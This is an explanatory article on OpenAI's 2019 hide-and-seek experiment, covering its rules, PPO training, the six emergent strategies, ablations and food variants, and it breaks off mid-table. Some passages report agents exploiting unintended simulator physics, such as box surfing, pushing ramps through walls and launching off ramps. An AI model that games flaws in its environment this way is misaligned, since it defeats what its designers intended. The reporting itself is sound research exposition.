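# Concealment strategies in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

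## The rules of the game and how the agents were trained

In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, two teams of simulated agents learned the game by competing against each other. Nobody programmed a way of hiding into them. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiding team learned to wall itself in with movable boxes and to lock away the objects that the seeking team used to get inside. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues reported the results in September 2019 in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* and presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020.

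Baker and colleagues were interested in tool use rather than concealment. They used hide-and-seek to test whether competition in a simple game could push agents to develop skills that no one had asked for. Their paper does not address what the hiders concealed, whether this kind of hiding is deception, or whether a hider has any understanding of what a seeker can see. The answers depend largely on the exact rules, so this section starts with them.

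Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Training adjusts the program's policy, a neural network that takes in what an agent observes and gives a probability for each available action. The agent draws its next action at random from those probabilities, which is how an untrained agent comes to try anything new.

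In a competitive game, the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponents are copies of the agent, so their skill always roughly matches its own. Earlier researchers had used self-play to train programs for backgammon, Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. A side effect of self-play, and the central idea of Baker and colleagues' paper, is that each side's progress creates a new problem for the other. Once hiders can build a shelter, seekers have to learn to get in, and once seekers can get in, hiders need a new defence. Baker and colleagues call this sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, a term from earlier work by Joel Leibo and others, and compare it to the arms races of biological evolution. A strategy that arises this way, without anyone programming it or rewarding it directly, is called emergent. The experiment produced six emergent strategies, from running away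 to locking down every loose box in the arena.

### The arena and the three actions

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each game has 1 to 3 hiders and 1 to 3 seekers. The arena contains 3 to 9 movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, as well as two movable ramps and immovable walls and rooms. The layout is random and changes from game to game, as do the team sizes and the number of boxes, so an agent cannot rely on memorising one good hiding place.

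The agents are spheres. At every time step an agent can do up to three things at once:

- It can move, by applying a force to itself along either horizontal axis or by turning on the spot.
- It can grab, which binds it to the closest object for as long as it keeps the grab switched on.
- It can lock an object in place, or unlock it.

Agents can grab and lock only objects that are in front of them and within a small radius. They have no action for building, hiding or jumping. Hiders make a shelter by repeatedly grabbing a box, dragging it somewhere, letting go and locking it, in a useful order.

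Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, and the whole course of the experiment depends on this rule. If any agent could release any lock, a seeker arriving at a shelter could unlock the nearest box and pull it away, so building the shelter would delay the seekers by only a few seconds. Under the team rule, the seekers can't move a box that the hiders have locked, just as they can't move the arena's walls. Seekers can also lock objects against the hiders, but the hiders get to the objects first, for a reason explained below. A lock stops an object from moving but doesn't stop agents from climbing on it, which the seekers eventually exploited.

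Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a smaller arena, mainly for illustration. The two arenas are easy to confuse because the strategies look alike. The small arena has one fixed room in a corner, with one or two doors. Two boxes start inside the room, and one ramp starts either inside or outside it. The seekers always start outside the room. Agents in this arena can lock boxes but not ramps, so hiders have to deal with the ramp another way.

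### How the game is scored

A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. The hiders can use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the arena.

For each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Each seeker receives −1 if all the hiders are hidden and +1 otherwise. An agent also receives −10 if it goes too far out of the play area, beyond a square 18 metres on a side.

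Suppose the hiders spend the preparation phase building, then stay out of sight for 120 of the 144 scoring steps and are in some seeker's view for the other 24, and nobody leaves the play area. The preparation phase adds nothing to the score, so each hider ends with 120 − 24 = +96 and each seeker with −96. (The preparation phase also lasts 96 steps, but this is a coincidence.) A hider's score can range from −144 to +144, and the two sides break even if the hiders are in view for exactly half of the scoring steps.

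All members of a team receive the same reward. If two of three hiders are sealed in a shelter but a seeker can see the third, all three receive −1, just as they would if the seekers had found everybody. A hider therefore gains nothing from a shelter that leaves a teammate in view. Only one seeker needs to see one hider for all the seekers to earn the full reward.

The score depends only on whether any hider is in view at that moment. Agents get no reward for moving or locking boxes, and seekers get none for catching or touching a hider. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023), a later re-implementation with flying agents, did give seekers an extra +1 for colliding with a hider. In OpenAI's game, seekers also get no reward for working out where the hiders are. A seeker right outside an occupied shelter, unable to see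 in, scores the same −1 as one lost at the far end of the arena.

### What each agent observes

Agents observe the game as lists of numbers, not camera images. These give the positions and velocities of the other agents and of the objects, the sizes of the boxes, each agent's team, and the time left in the preparation phase. Before the policy receives them, the environment masks the data for every entity the agent cannot see. An entity counts as visible only if the agent has an unobstructed line of sight to it and it lies within a 135-degree cone centered on the direction the agent faces. OpenAI wrote in the announcement accompanying the paper that an agent "has no information of" masked objects, so when a box is behind a wall, the policy receives no data about it at that step.

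Range sensors and memory partly make up for an agent's limited cone of vision. Each agent has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body, which measure distances roughly as lidar does. They cover the directions outside the cone, so an agent can detect something close behind it. Each agent's policy also contains a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries a set of numbers from one time step to the next and updates them at each step. An agent that saw a ramp a moment ago and has since turned away can therefore still act on the ramp's position, if training has shaped the memory to keep it. Agents do not share their memories, even with teammates.

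A hider's reward depends on whether a seeker has it in view, but its observations don't include this. The reward is used to train the policy and is not an input to it. A hider can observe a seeker in front of it and the direction that seeker is moving, and it has to rely on cues like these to avoid being seen.

### What the written rules leave open

The paper gives the test for what an agent can observe, but not for when a hider counts as "seen" in the scoring. Baker and colleagues describe the hiders' task as avoiding line of sight from the seekers and the seekers' task as keeping vision of the hiders. Line of sight is mutual and does not depend on where anyone is facing, whereas vision in this game also requires the hider to be within the seeker's cone of vision. If a hider stands in the open directly behind a seeker, a line of sight exists but the seeker does not see the hider, so it is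 unclear whether the hider scores +1 or −1. The more natural reading is that the scoring uses the same test as the observations and the hider is safe, because the simulator already has to work out who can observe whom at every step and the rule itself uses the word "seen". This is an inference from the wording, and OpenAI's announcement, which repeats the same phrases, does not confirm it.

A second gap matters more for concealment. The seekers are "immobilized" during the preparation phase, but it is unclear whether they can still see. If they can, a seeker facing the right way could watch the hiders move boxes into a corner and may remember this in the scoring phase. If they cannot, every seeker starts the scoring phase without knowing where the hiders went.

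Neither the paper nor the announcement states whether the seekers could watch the hiders during the preparation phase. *SRL* (2023), a paper on software for large-scale training that reproduced the experiment, states only that the seekers are not allowed to move. There are some hints that they could watch. Baker and colleagues state the masking rule without any exception for the preparation phase, which, taken literally, means that a frozen seeker observes any hider in its cone of vision. They also list the time left in that phase among the things that every agent observes, including seekers, but this is weak evidence because hiders and seekers run on the same network and would have the same inputs whether or not both had a use for them. Kamal and colleagues state that motionless seekers in their own version do observe any hider that enters their field of vision, but they wrote a different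 environment with different agents, so their choice is no evidence about OpenAI's. Any claim about what the hiders kept from the seekers during preparation therefore has to allow for both possibilities.

### How training turned the score into behaviour

In the experiments that Baker and colleagues report, all the agents, hiders and seekers alike, share the same policy parameters, and one of the network's inputs indicates the agent's role. Each agent runs the network on its own observations and with its own memory, so no central controller directs a team. Sharing parameters was convenient but not necessary, since agents with separate parameters also reached all six stages, though after more games. Sharing also means that the parameters that control a hider have also controlled seekers.

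The network first converts each visible entity into a vector of numbers. A self-attention layer then relates the entities to one another, much as large language models relate words. The network averages the result into a summary of fixed size, so the same policy can handle three boxes or nine. The summary passes through the memory layer to three outputs, which determine the movement, the grab and the lock. The default version of the model has about 1.6 million parameters, which is tiny compared with later AI systems.

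The training method is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that was already standard at the time. Many computers play games with the current policy and record what happened. For every action on record, the algorithm estimates an advantage: how much better or worse things went than one would have expected in that situation. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The "proximal" part limits how far any one update can go. Write *r* for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and *A* for the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

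min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A* ),

where "clip" holds *r* between 0.8 and 1.2. If the old policy locked a box in some situation 10% of the time and locking turned out well, the update has a reason to raise that figure to 12% and none to raise it further. The next round of games then tests the slightly changed policy. Small steps matter here because one lucky game says little, and a large change based on it could wreck a policy that took millions of games to form.

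The expected reward comes from a second network, the value function, which estimates how much reward an agent will collect from the current situation onwards. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.998 for each step of delay, so at the first step of the game, a reward that arrives just after the preparation phase still counts for about 83% of its full value.

The value function is especially important for the hiders because their actions in the preparation phase earn no immediate reward. Suppose a hider locks a box at step 10. The first reward comes at step 97. The algorithm calculates the advantage of locking the box by adding up the prediction errors that follow, which are rewards or changes in the value estimate that the value function had not predicted. Each error counts for about 5% less than the one a step before it, so an error 13 steps away has half weight and one 87 steps away has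 about 1%. The eventual reward therefore hardly contributes directly to the advantage of locking the box. Instead, the action gets credit immediately if the value function's estimate of the hiders' prospects rises once the box is locked. If the value function could not tell a promising half-built shelter from a useless one, the hiders would have very little to learn from.

To make those estimates accurate, Baker and colleagues gave the value function the complete state of the arena, including things hidden from the policy, such as a seeker behind a wall or a ramp in the next room. When they masked the value function's inputs as well, training with the same amount of computing never got beyond the third of the six stages. The value function is used only during training, to evaluate the agent's actions. After training, only the policy runs, using what its own agent can observe and remember,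 so a trained hider never receives the position of a seeker it cannot see.

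## The six stages of hiding and seeking

Baker and colleagues divide the training into six stages, each named after the strategy that appeared in it: running and chasing, shelter building, ramp use, ramp defence, box surfing and surf defence. Nothing in the training procedure marks where a stage begins, so the researchers placed the boundaries by tracking how far any box or ramp moved, how many of each the agents locked, and how much of this happened in the preparation phase. At least one of these measures visibly changes when a strategy takes hold.

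Baker and colleagues report that shelters appeared after about 25 million games, ramp use 75 million games later, ramp defence 10 million after that, and box surfing after about 380 million games in all. Press accounts give slightly different figures. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019) puts box surfing at almost 390 million games and surf defence at 458 million, whereas TechTalks' *What happens when AI plays hide-and-seek 500 million times* (2019) puts surf defence at 480 million. These differences matter little because a strategy goes from rare accident to habit over millions of games, and the researchers averaged over three separate training runs. A difference of 10 or 20 million games could therefore depend on how common a strategy must be before it is counted. TechTalks also reports that the hiders began locking ramps a couple of hundred million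 games after the seekers began using them. That is too far from the paper's 10 million to be explained in the same way, and the paper is the safer source.

| Stage | Team with the new strategy | Total games when it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Shelter building | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million |
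| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million (Quanta Magazine: almost 390 million) |
| Surf defence | Hiders | 458 million (Quanta Magazine) or 480 million (TechTalks) |

Baker and colleagues trace one game from each stage. The walk-throughs below instead use a single imaginary layout, to make the stages easier to compare. Two hiders and two seekers share an arena with two ramps and five boxes, three of them long. Two immovable walls meet in a corner that two long boxes can close off. The step counts are also made up, but the moves are the ones the researchers describe.

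### Running and chasing

At the start of training, the agents act at random. Quanta Magazine compares them to confused toddlers, scurrying forwards and backwards. The hiders then learn to run away, and the seekers learn to chase them.

A hider can't escape view just by moving farther away, because agents' vision has no maximum range. Running away helps when it takes the hider behind a wall or a box, or behind the seeker's back if the scoring accounts for where the seeker is facing. Seekers have a reason to chase because a seeker that stays close and turns as the hider turns keeps the hider in view and collects +1 at every step.

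In the example layout, both hiders spend the preparation phase getting behind a wall. The seekers come round the wall 40 steps after their release and keep at least one hider in view for the remaining 104 steps, so each hider ends the game with a score of 40 − 104 = −64.

A wall gives cover from only one side, so a hider must move again once a seeker walks around it. Cover on every side would protect the hiders better, and the many boxes in the arena could provide it.

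### Shelter building

After about 25 million games, the hiders begin to build shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. They move and lock boxes far more during the preparation phase than they did in earlier games.

A closed shelter blocks every line of sight from the arena floor. It has no roof, but the boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so at this stage the open top does not expose the hiders. The hiders lock the boxes so that the seekers cannot pull the walls apart. Because the hiders share a reward, all of them have to be inside before the last gap closes.

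In the example, each hider drags one long box to the corner. They fit the boxes together from the inside and lock them before the 96-step preparation phase ends. The seekers then circle the shelter for the rest of the game. Each hider scores +144, the maximum, and each seeker scores −144.

The hiders could learn this procedure gradually, because training can reinforce each part separately. A single box in front of a corner blocks some lines of sight and keeps the hiders out of view for a few more steps. A second box hides them for longer, and locking becomes useful once seekers knock boxes aside or pull at them. This account is inferred from the reward and the training method, not measured by the researchers, but it would help explain why shelters appeared so early.

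For the seekers, chasing is now worthless. To score, they have to look in from above.

### Ramp use

After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp to the edge of the shelter, run up it and jump inside. Agents have no jump action, so the run itself carries them over the wall. Since the score depends on sight, the seekers start scoring as soon as one of them sees a hider, which may well be before that seeker lands.

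This stage appears in the statistics as more ramp movement after the preparation phase. In the example layout, one seeker drags a ramp across the arena, sets its high end against a long box, goes round to the low end and runs up, which takes 60 steps. The hiders are out of view for those 60 steps and visible for the other 84, so each ends with a reward of −24 instead of the +144 for staying hidden throughout.

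The long delay probably occurs because several things have to go right before a ramp helps the seekers. They gain nothing from a ramp that is only halfway to the shelter, or from one that stands against it the wrong way round, whereas a half-built shelter already hides its builders from some directions. Luck may have helped the seekers. The layout changes from game to game, so the hiders must have built some shelters beside a ramp, where a seeker could get in by accident without moving anything.

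The shelter's walls are still locked and still block the view from the floor, but the hiders are now vulnerable because they have left a movable ramp outside.

### Ramp defence

Only 10 million games later, the hiders learn to counter the seekers' use of ramps. Before building their shelter, they drag the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from the shelter site, and lock them there. Ramp movement and ramp locking both increase during the preparation phase.

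The hiders need to both move the ramps away from their building site and lock them. Seekers could bring back a ramp that was moved but not locked. They could also use a locked ramp near the building site to get over the wall, because agents can climb locked objects.

Quanta Magazine illustrates a second version of the defence, in which hiders took the ramps into the shelter so that seekers could not use them to get in.

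The hiders may have learned ramp defence so quickly because they already knew how to grab, drag and lock objects, and had been doing this with boxes for 85 million games. They had to apply the same actions to ramps, and do so early enough.

The hiders now have little time in the preparation phase. In the example layout, they have 96 steps to deal with two ramps and two long boxes. If they split the work evenly, each hider has two objects and 48 steps for each. A hider on its own would have 24 steps for each object and would still need to get back to the corner. *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019), the World Economic Forum's reprint of a report by the news site TechCrunch, reports that there was often not enough time for both hiders to go after ramps, so one prepared the shelter while the other went on "ramp patrol".

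If the hiders finish in time, the example game returns to +144 for them. The researchers thought that ramp defence might be the end of the sequence. About 270 million games, well over half of all the training up to the final stage, passed between ramp defence and box surfing without either team finding another major strategy. But the hiders' routine still left the seekers with ramps they could climb and spare boxes they could move.

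### Box surfing

After about 380 million games, the seekers began to use ramps and boxes together. A seeker drags an unlocked box to the edge of the play area, where the hiders have locked a ramp. It climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The box then moves when the seeker moves, so the seeker can ride it to the shelter and look over the wall or drop inside.

A person standing on a real box could not move it this way. People walk by pushing backwards against the ground, but someone who stands on a box and holds on to it can push only against the box. The push and the grip cancel out, just as nobody can lift a chair while sitting on it. The simulated agents have no legs. Their movement action applies a force directly to the agent's body, and Baker and colleagues explain that it does so whether or not the agent is on the ground. Grabbing fixes the agent to the box, so the force moves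 both.

Elementary mechanics gives the condition for this. Suppose the agent has mass *m*, the box has mass *M*, the agent pushes itself with force *F*, and the coefficient of friction between box and floor is *μ*. On a simple model of friction, the two accelerate together at

*a* = *F* / (*m* + *M*) − *μg*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. They start to move whenever *F* is greater than *μ*(*m* + *M*)*g*, that is, whenever the agent can push itself hard enough to overcome the friction under the loaded box. Without the grab, the same push would tend to send the agent off the edge and leave the box behind. If the designers had allowed agents to push themselves only while touching the floor, a seeker on a box would have been stuck there.

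Surfing defeats ramp defence, in which the hiders keep ramps away from their shelter. A seeker on the floor needs a ramp at the shelter, but a surfing seeker needs one only to get onto a box, so it can use a locked ramp at the far end of the arena. Quanta Magazine points out that surfing also lets the seeker move around while looking over walls and so search for hiders from above, which a ramp beside the shelter never allowed.

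In the example layout, the hiders lock both ramps at the edge, close the corner with two long boxes and leave three boxes loose. A seeker fetches one of the three, climbs onto it from a ramp and rides it to the corner. Suppose that takes 90 of the 144 steps. The hiders are in view for the last 54, so each scores 90 − 54 = +36. That is still a win, but a poor one compared with +144. Each step the seekers save lowers each hider's score by two points, because a −1 replaces a +1. If the whole manoeuvre takes fewer than 72 steps, the seekers come out ahead.

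The wait of 270 million games for surfing makes sense because surfing takes even more steps than ramp use. The first step, dragging a box away from the shelter to a ramp that leads nowhere, seems useless until the seekers complete all the others. The statistics show that boxes moved more after the preparation phase once surfing emerged.

### Surf defence

The hiders' last new strategy was to lock every box, including the ones they didn't need, before building the shelter. A surfing seeker has to move a box to the ramp and then to the shelter, and it can't move a box that the hiders have locked. The hiders have to lock the outside boxes first because they can't reach them after sealing themselves in.

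In principle, the hiders could also have stopped surfing by shutting both ramps inside the shelter, which would have left the seekers no way to get onto a box. They probably focused on locking boxes instead because training changes behaviour in small steps. A team that already moves the ramps to the edge can make surfing a little harder with each additional box it locks, while storing the ramps in the shelter would mean changing a routine that otherwise worked.

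Locking everything takes a lot of time. An arena can contain eleven objects, nine boxes and two ramps. A lone hider has 96 steps, fewer than nine for each object, and must also use them to travel between objects, drag the ramps away and build the shelter. Three hiders who share the work evenly have about 26 steps for each object.

Late in training, Baker and colleagues counted the boxes that hiding teams of different sizes locked during the preparation phase. Compared with a lone hider, teams of two locked 25% more boxes in total, and teams of three locked 36% more. The researchers take this as a sign that larger teams divide the labour.

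Three hiders get more done than one, but far less than three times as much. Part of the reason may be that extra hiders often have nothing left to do. In a game with only three boxes, for example, a lone hider may manage to lock them all. The figures also don't show how the hiders divide the work. Hiders cannot send each other messages, but a hider can see a teammate in front of it and whatever that teammate has locked. A habit of going to the nearest unlocked box would spread a team across the arena without any plan.

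The time limit also helps to explain why the hiders' reward kept falling even after surf defence had appeared. According to the researchers, this is probably because teams of one or two hiders often do not have time to lock all the boxes. They note more generally that a team's reward does not always rise when it discovers a new skill.

In the example, suppose the two hiders lock four of the five boxes and run out of time. The seekers need only one box to surf on, so the locks may delay them but do not stop them, and the hiders score about +36 as before. Meanwhile, the seekers get better at surfing. If they cut the ride from 90 steps to 60, the hiders' score drops from +36 to −24, even though the hiders now lock more boxes than before. Teams of three may do well at the same time, but the reported reward is an average over teams of all sizes. So although the sixth stage is the last new strategy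 the researchers observed, it is not a final victory for the hiders.

### Hiding behind a moving box

Shelters were the most effective way to hide, but Baker and colleagues also observed hiders using boxes as movable shields. A hider would grab a box and keep it between itself and a seeker to block the seeker's line of sight as they both moved.

A shield takes very little time to set up because the hider needs only one box and doesn't have to lock it. But the box covers only one side, so the hider has to keep turning it towards the seeker for the rest of the game. Two seekers approaching from different directions can get round it. A locked shelter works against any number of seekers on the floor, and the hiders inside can stand still.

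The penalty for leaving the play area is there to prevent an extreme form of the same behaviour. Without it, in rare cases, hiders learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Packt, a technology publisher, lists this among the surprising behaviours from OpenAI's announcement. Only the rules limit how far a hider can run, and one that keeps moving outwards with a box behind it can stay out of sight without building anything. The penalty is −10, the same as for ten steps in a seeker's view.

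### The quadrant arena

Hiding is simpler in the smaller arena because one corner of the floor is a fixed room. The hiders learn to seal it by pushing the boxes into the doorways and locking them. The seekers learn to move the ramp up to the outside of the room and climb over the wall.

The hiders cannot lock ramps in this arena, so a seeker could retrieve any ramp left at a distance. The hiders learn instead to pull the ramp into the room before blocking the doors, which keeps it out of the seekers' reach. If the ramp starts inside the room, they only need to block the doors.

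The researchers also saw one hider pass a box to another at this stage. Passing saves a trip when one hider is near the box and its teammate is near the door, and the hiders have little time to spare if one of them also has to go out for the ramp.

According to TechTalks, which describes OpenAI's video of two hiders playing two seekers, the whole sequence in this small arena took about 50 million games. In the large arena, the agents needed more than twice as many to get from random movement to ramp defence. The small arena has fewer objects, and its fixed walls leave the hiders little to build. The sequence is also shorter, because once the ramp and boxes are in the room or its doorways, the seekers have nothing to climb or ride on. They can't box surf, so the hiders don't need to learn a defence against it.

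### Which behaviours surprised the researchers

Bowen Baker, the paper's first author, told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected box surfing but found it exciting when it happened. In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Benson quotes him as saying the team was "most surprised to see box surfing emerge". The team had predicted that agents would chase, hide and build shelters, Quanta reports, and none of the first four stages was unexpected. Surf defence seems to have attracted no such comment, and locking the boxes to stop surfing is similar to the earlier tactic of locking the ramps.

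OpenAI described some of the six strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported". Surfing fits that description best. The designers wrote the rules that let agents push themselves and grip boxes, and no rule kept agents off the boxes, but nobody had considered what the rules would allow in combination.

The agents found other gaps in the simulated physics that did not become separate stages. Some hiders forced ramps out of the play area, and Benson reports that they pushed them through the outside walls. This kind of simulator keeps solid objects apart by pushing back when they begin to overlap, and a hard enough shove at the wrong spot can probably drive one object through another. Seekers could not use a ramp outside the arena to climb over a wall or onto a box.

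The seekers had their own ramp exploit. If they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they could launch themselves upwards. TechTalks describes them flying over the playing field and spotting the hiders from the air. Like surfing, this got a seeker above the shelter without having to move a ramp to its wall.

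## What the strategies depended on

Baker and colleagues call the six strategies emergent because the agents were never directly rewarded for them. But the designers supplied the boxes, the ramps, the team rule for locks and the hiders' head start, so competition may not fully explain the strategies. The researchers also tested variations of the game, which partly show how much the strategies depended on these features.

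A hide-and-seek game with no movable objects gives a rough baseline. Carrizales, Zhang and Bihl (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adversarial Environments*, trained one hider and one seeker in an arena with fixed walls. The agents could only move and turn, so no amount of training could take them beyond fleeing and chasing. Fleeing seldom saved the hider. When each agent always knew the other's direction and distance, the seeker caught the hider in at least 93 of 100 test games in arenas like the training ones. Unlike OpenAI's game, this one rewarded the hider for not being touched rather than for not being seen, so it is not an exact match for OpenAI's game without the boxes.

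Baker and colleagues found that smaller changes to the tools, such as changing the minimum number of long boxes or giving each agent its own lock in place of the team lock, could drastically increase the amount of training the agents needed. With individual locks, a hider presumably can't unlock a box that a teammate has locked in the wrong place, so a mistake in the preparation phase is harder to fix. None of the reported variations removes the preparation phase from the main game, so the value of the hiders' head start is unknown.

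### Variety in the arenas

Baker and colleagues reduced the variety of the arenas step by step and counted the stages that still appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
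| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with boxes as moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

One hider playing against one seeker still went through all six stages, even with seven boxes whose shapes never changed. So none of the strategies requires teammates, although larger teams of hiders lock more boxes.

Removing the walls had a larger effect. With full teams and varied boxes, it cut the sequence from six stages to four. With one agent on each side, it left only two stages, and the hider carried a box as a shield instead of building a shelter. This is probably because walls can serve as part of a shelter. A lone hider can close off a corner with two long boxes, but in the open it needs to fit at least three end to end in the same 96 steps.

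In the last row, where the starting positions were fixed as well, the agents again reached two stages, but Baker and colleagues don't mention moving shields. The hiders may have built a proper shelter, since an agent that always starts in the same place among the same seven boxes can learn one fixed routine. The researchers kept the batch size (explained below) constant across all these runs, but a missing stage might still have appeared with more training.

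Here, a narrower range of situations was harder to learn, contrary to what one might expect. Baker and colleagues note that tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward. Random layouts may help by sometimes placing an agent where it needs only the last few of those actions.

There is independent support for this explanation. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, begin with a toy game in which one player must win *n* rounds of rock-paper-scissors in a row to get any reward. If both players choose at random, this happens with probability

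(1/3)<sup>*n*</sup>,

or once in 59,049 attempts for ten rounds. Now suppose that training can start in the last round. The player learns what that round is worth, then practises the round before it, and so on. Each round takes about the same number of attempts, so the total grows in proportion to *n* instead of 3<sup>*n*</sup>. Ramp use is a similar problem, since only its last step pays.

Chen and colleagues then applied the idea to a version of OpenAI's small arena with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. They started about 70% of new games from situations saved from earlier games, favouring those where the estimated value was changing quickly or where the two sides' estimates disagreed. These games tended to start with the hiders inside the room while they were learning to build, and with the seekers close to the walls while they were learning to use the ramp. The agents went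 through running and chasing, shelter building, ramp use and ramp defence with half the training data that ordinary self-play needed.

Chen and colleagues' work therefore replicates the first four stages and improves on the method. It also suggests that much of the training in the original experiment was spent waiting for a lucky starting position.

### The scale of training

Variety alone was not enough. The agents also needed large batches, a batch being the set of recorded experience over which the algorithm averages when it adjusts the policy. In the default set-up, a batch contains 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each, or 640,000 steps. With batches of this size, the agents took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence. The training lasted 34 hours. (Adding up the intervals that Baker and colleagues give for the separate stages puts ramp defence at about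 110 million games. They may have used a stricter test of when a strategy had arrived for the larger figure.)

Cutting the batch to 32,000 chunks barely changed the number of games the agents needed, though training took longer in real time. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never converged and the agents never reached ramp defence.

The cause is probably noise. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate from 8,000 chunks is about 2.8 times as noisy as one from 64,000. If only a few games in a thousand contain a successful ramp attack, the extra noise can obscure the evidence that ramps are useful. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tried the same game with a quarter of OpenAI's batch size could reasonably have concluded that hide-and-seek doesn't lead to ramp defence.

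The value function's full view of the arena mattered about as much. Without it, the sequence of strategies stopped at ramp use. The self-attention layer was less important. A simpler network without that layer needed more games to reach ramp defence but took slightly less time, because each update required less computation.

### Food and the trapping of seekers

Baker and colleagues also changed what the agents were rewarded for. In one version, they placed five food pellets close together in the middle of the arena. After the preparation phase, each pellet earned the hiders +1 per time step as long as a hider was close enough to see the food and the seekers could see no hiders. The hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena, build their shelter around the food and eat inside it.

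This game went through the first four stages, and the amount of food the hiders ate changed with each one. It fell while the seekers were learning to chase, rose once the hiders could build, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps.

A second version had a single pellet that disappeared when a hider came near and reappeared somewhere else in a central square. To keep eating, three hiders with eight long boxes had to enclose the whole square. The size of the square turned out to be critical:

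- With sides one-sixth as long as the arena's (2.8% of its area), the hiders learned to build the large shelter after about 15 billion samples of experience.
- With sides of one-fifth (4%), they needed about 45 billion.
- With sides of one-quarter (6.25%), they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

A moderately larger square tripled the training needed for the behaviour to appear, and a further increase eliminated it. The extra reward was still available in the largest square, but a small shelter was easier to find and already brought a high reward.

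In the third version, the reward depended only on pellets, not on sight. The researchers scattered 50 pellets over a central square two-thirds as wide as the arena. Whenever a seeker collected one, every seeker received +3 and every hider −3. A game lasted 200 steps. The seekers couldn't move for the first 100, and the hiders couldn't move for the last 60. There were three hiders, two seekers and seven long boxes.

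After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in. Baker and colleagues had hoped that the hiders would build a large shelter over as much of the food as possible, but they never did. Two hiders pushed the seekers while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in the corner, the third hider quickly fetched a box to start the trap, leaving its teammates a way out. The hiders used two long boxes to secure the trap. The researchers write that this was "completely surprising to us".

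Small changes to a penalty affected how the hiders carried out the trick and how long they took to learn it. In the version just described, hiders lost a point for being too close to a wall after the preparation phase. Without that penalty, they learned the trick with half as much training, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the hiders took twice as long to learn, kept to the middle of the arena, and used a long box to push the seekers away.

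Trapping is emergent in the same sense as shelter building and depends just as heavily on a human-written rule, because it works only on seekers that cannot move. It also helps separate building from hiding, since the hiders in this game grab, drag and enclose much as they do in the main one, but use these skills for confinement when they get no reward for staying out of sight. Seekers in the main game are also immobile at first, and a seeker enclosed by boxes would see as little of the arena as one outside a shelter, yet none of the six stages involves trapping.

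### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues argue that competition leads to more recognisably human skills than intrinsic motivation, the main alternative as a source of unsupervised learning. Intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, somewhat like curiosity, without giving it an opponent or a task.

The simplest version counts visits. If the agent has been in a situation *N* times, it receives

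0.1 / √*N*,

so the first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers started the agents and objects in one quarter of the arena, to make sure that there was something new to find. They then measured how far the agents and the boxes moved.

The result depended on which details distinguished one situation from another in the count. When only the boxes' positions on the floor mattered, a single agent moved around a lot and kept pushing boxes. Movement, especially of boxes, dropped when the boxes' rotation and speed were included, and it was also low when the count included everything that one to three agents could observe.

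The number of possible situations may explain this. The researchers divided each measurement into 30 intervals, so the position of one box on the floor can take 30 × 30 = 900 values. Adding an angle and two components of velocity raises this to 30<sup>5</sup>, or about 24 million. Almost any movement then produces a situation the agent has never counted before, so it has little reason to push a box across the room. A more advanced method, random network distillation, did slightly better with the full observations. It rewards an agent for situations in which one network fails to predict the output of another, which happens mostly when the situation is unfamiliar.

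Baker and colleagues consider counting severely limited because a person has to decide in advance that box positions matter. That is a fair criticism, but hide-and-seek also depended on human choices. Someone had to think of rewarding seekers for seeing hiders and hiders for staying out of sight, and to provide boxes that could block a view. Distance moved is also a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge by calling it a proxy. An agent that drags a box around aimlessly all game scores higher than a hider that moves a box a short distance once, locks it and sits still.

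### Five tests of transfer

To find out whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game, Baker and colleagues designed five single-agent tests with the same kinds of objects and actions. They took agents trained on hide-and-seek, replaced the last layer of their networks with an untrained one and continued training them on each test. For comparison, they did the same with agents trained by count-based curiosity, and also trained agents from scratch on each test.

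| Test | What the agent has to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left and right, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
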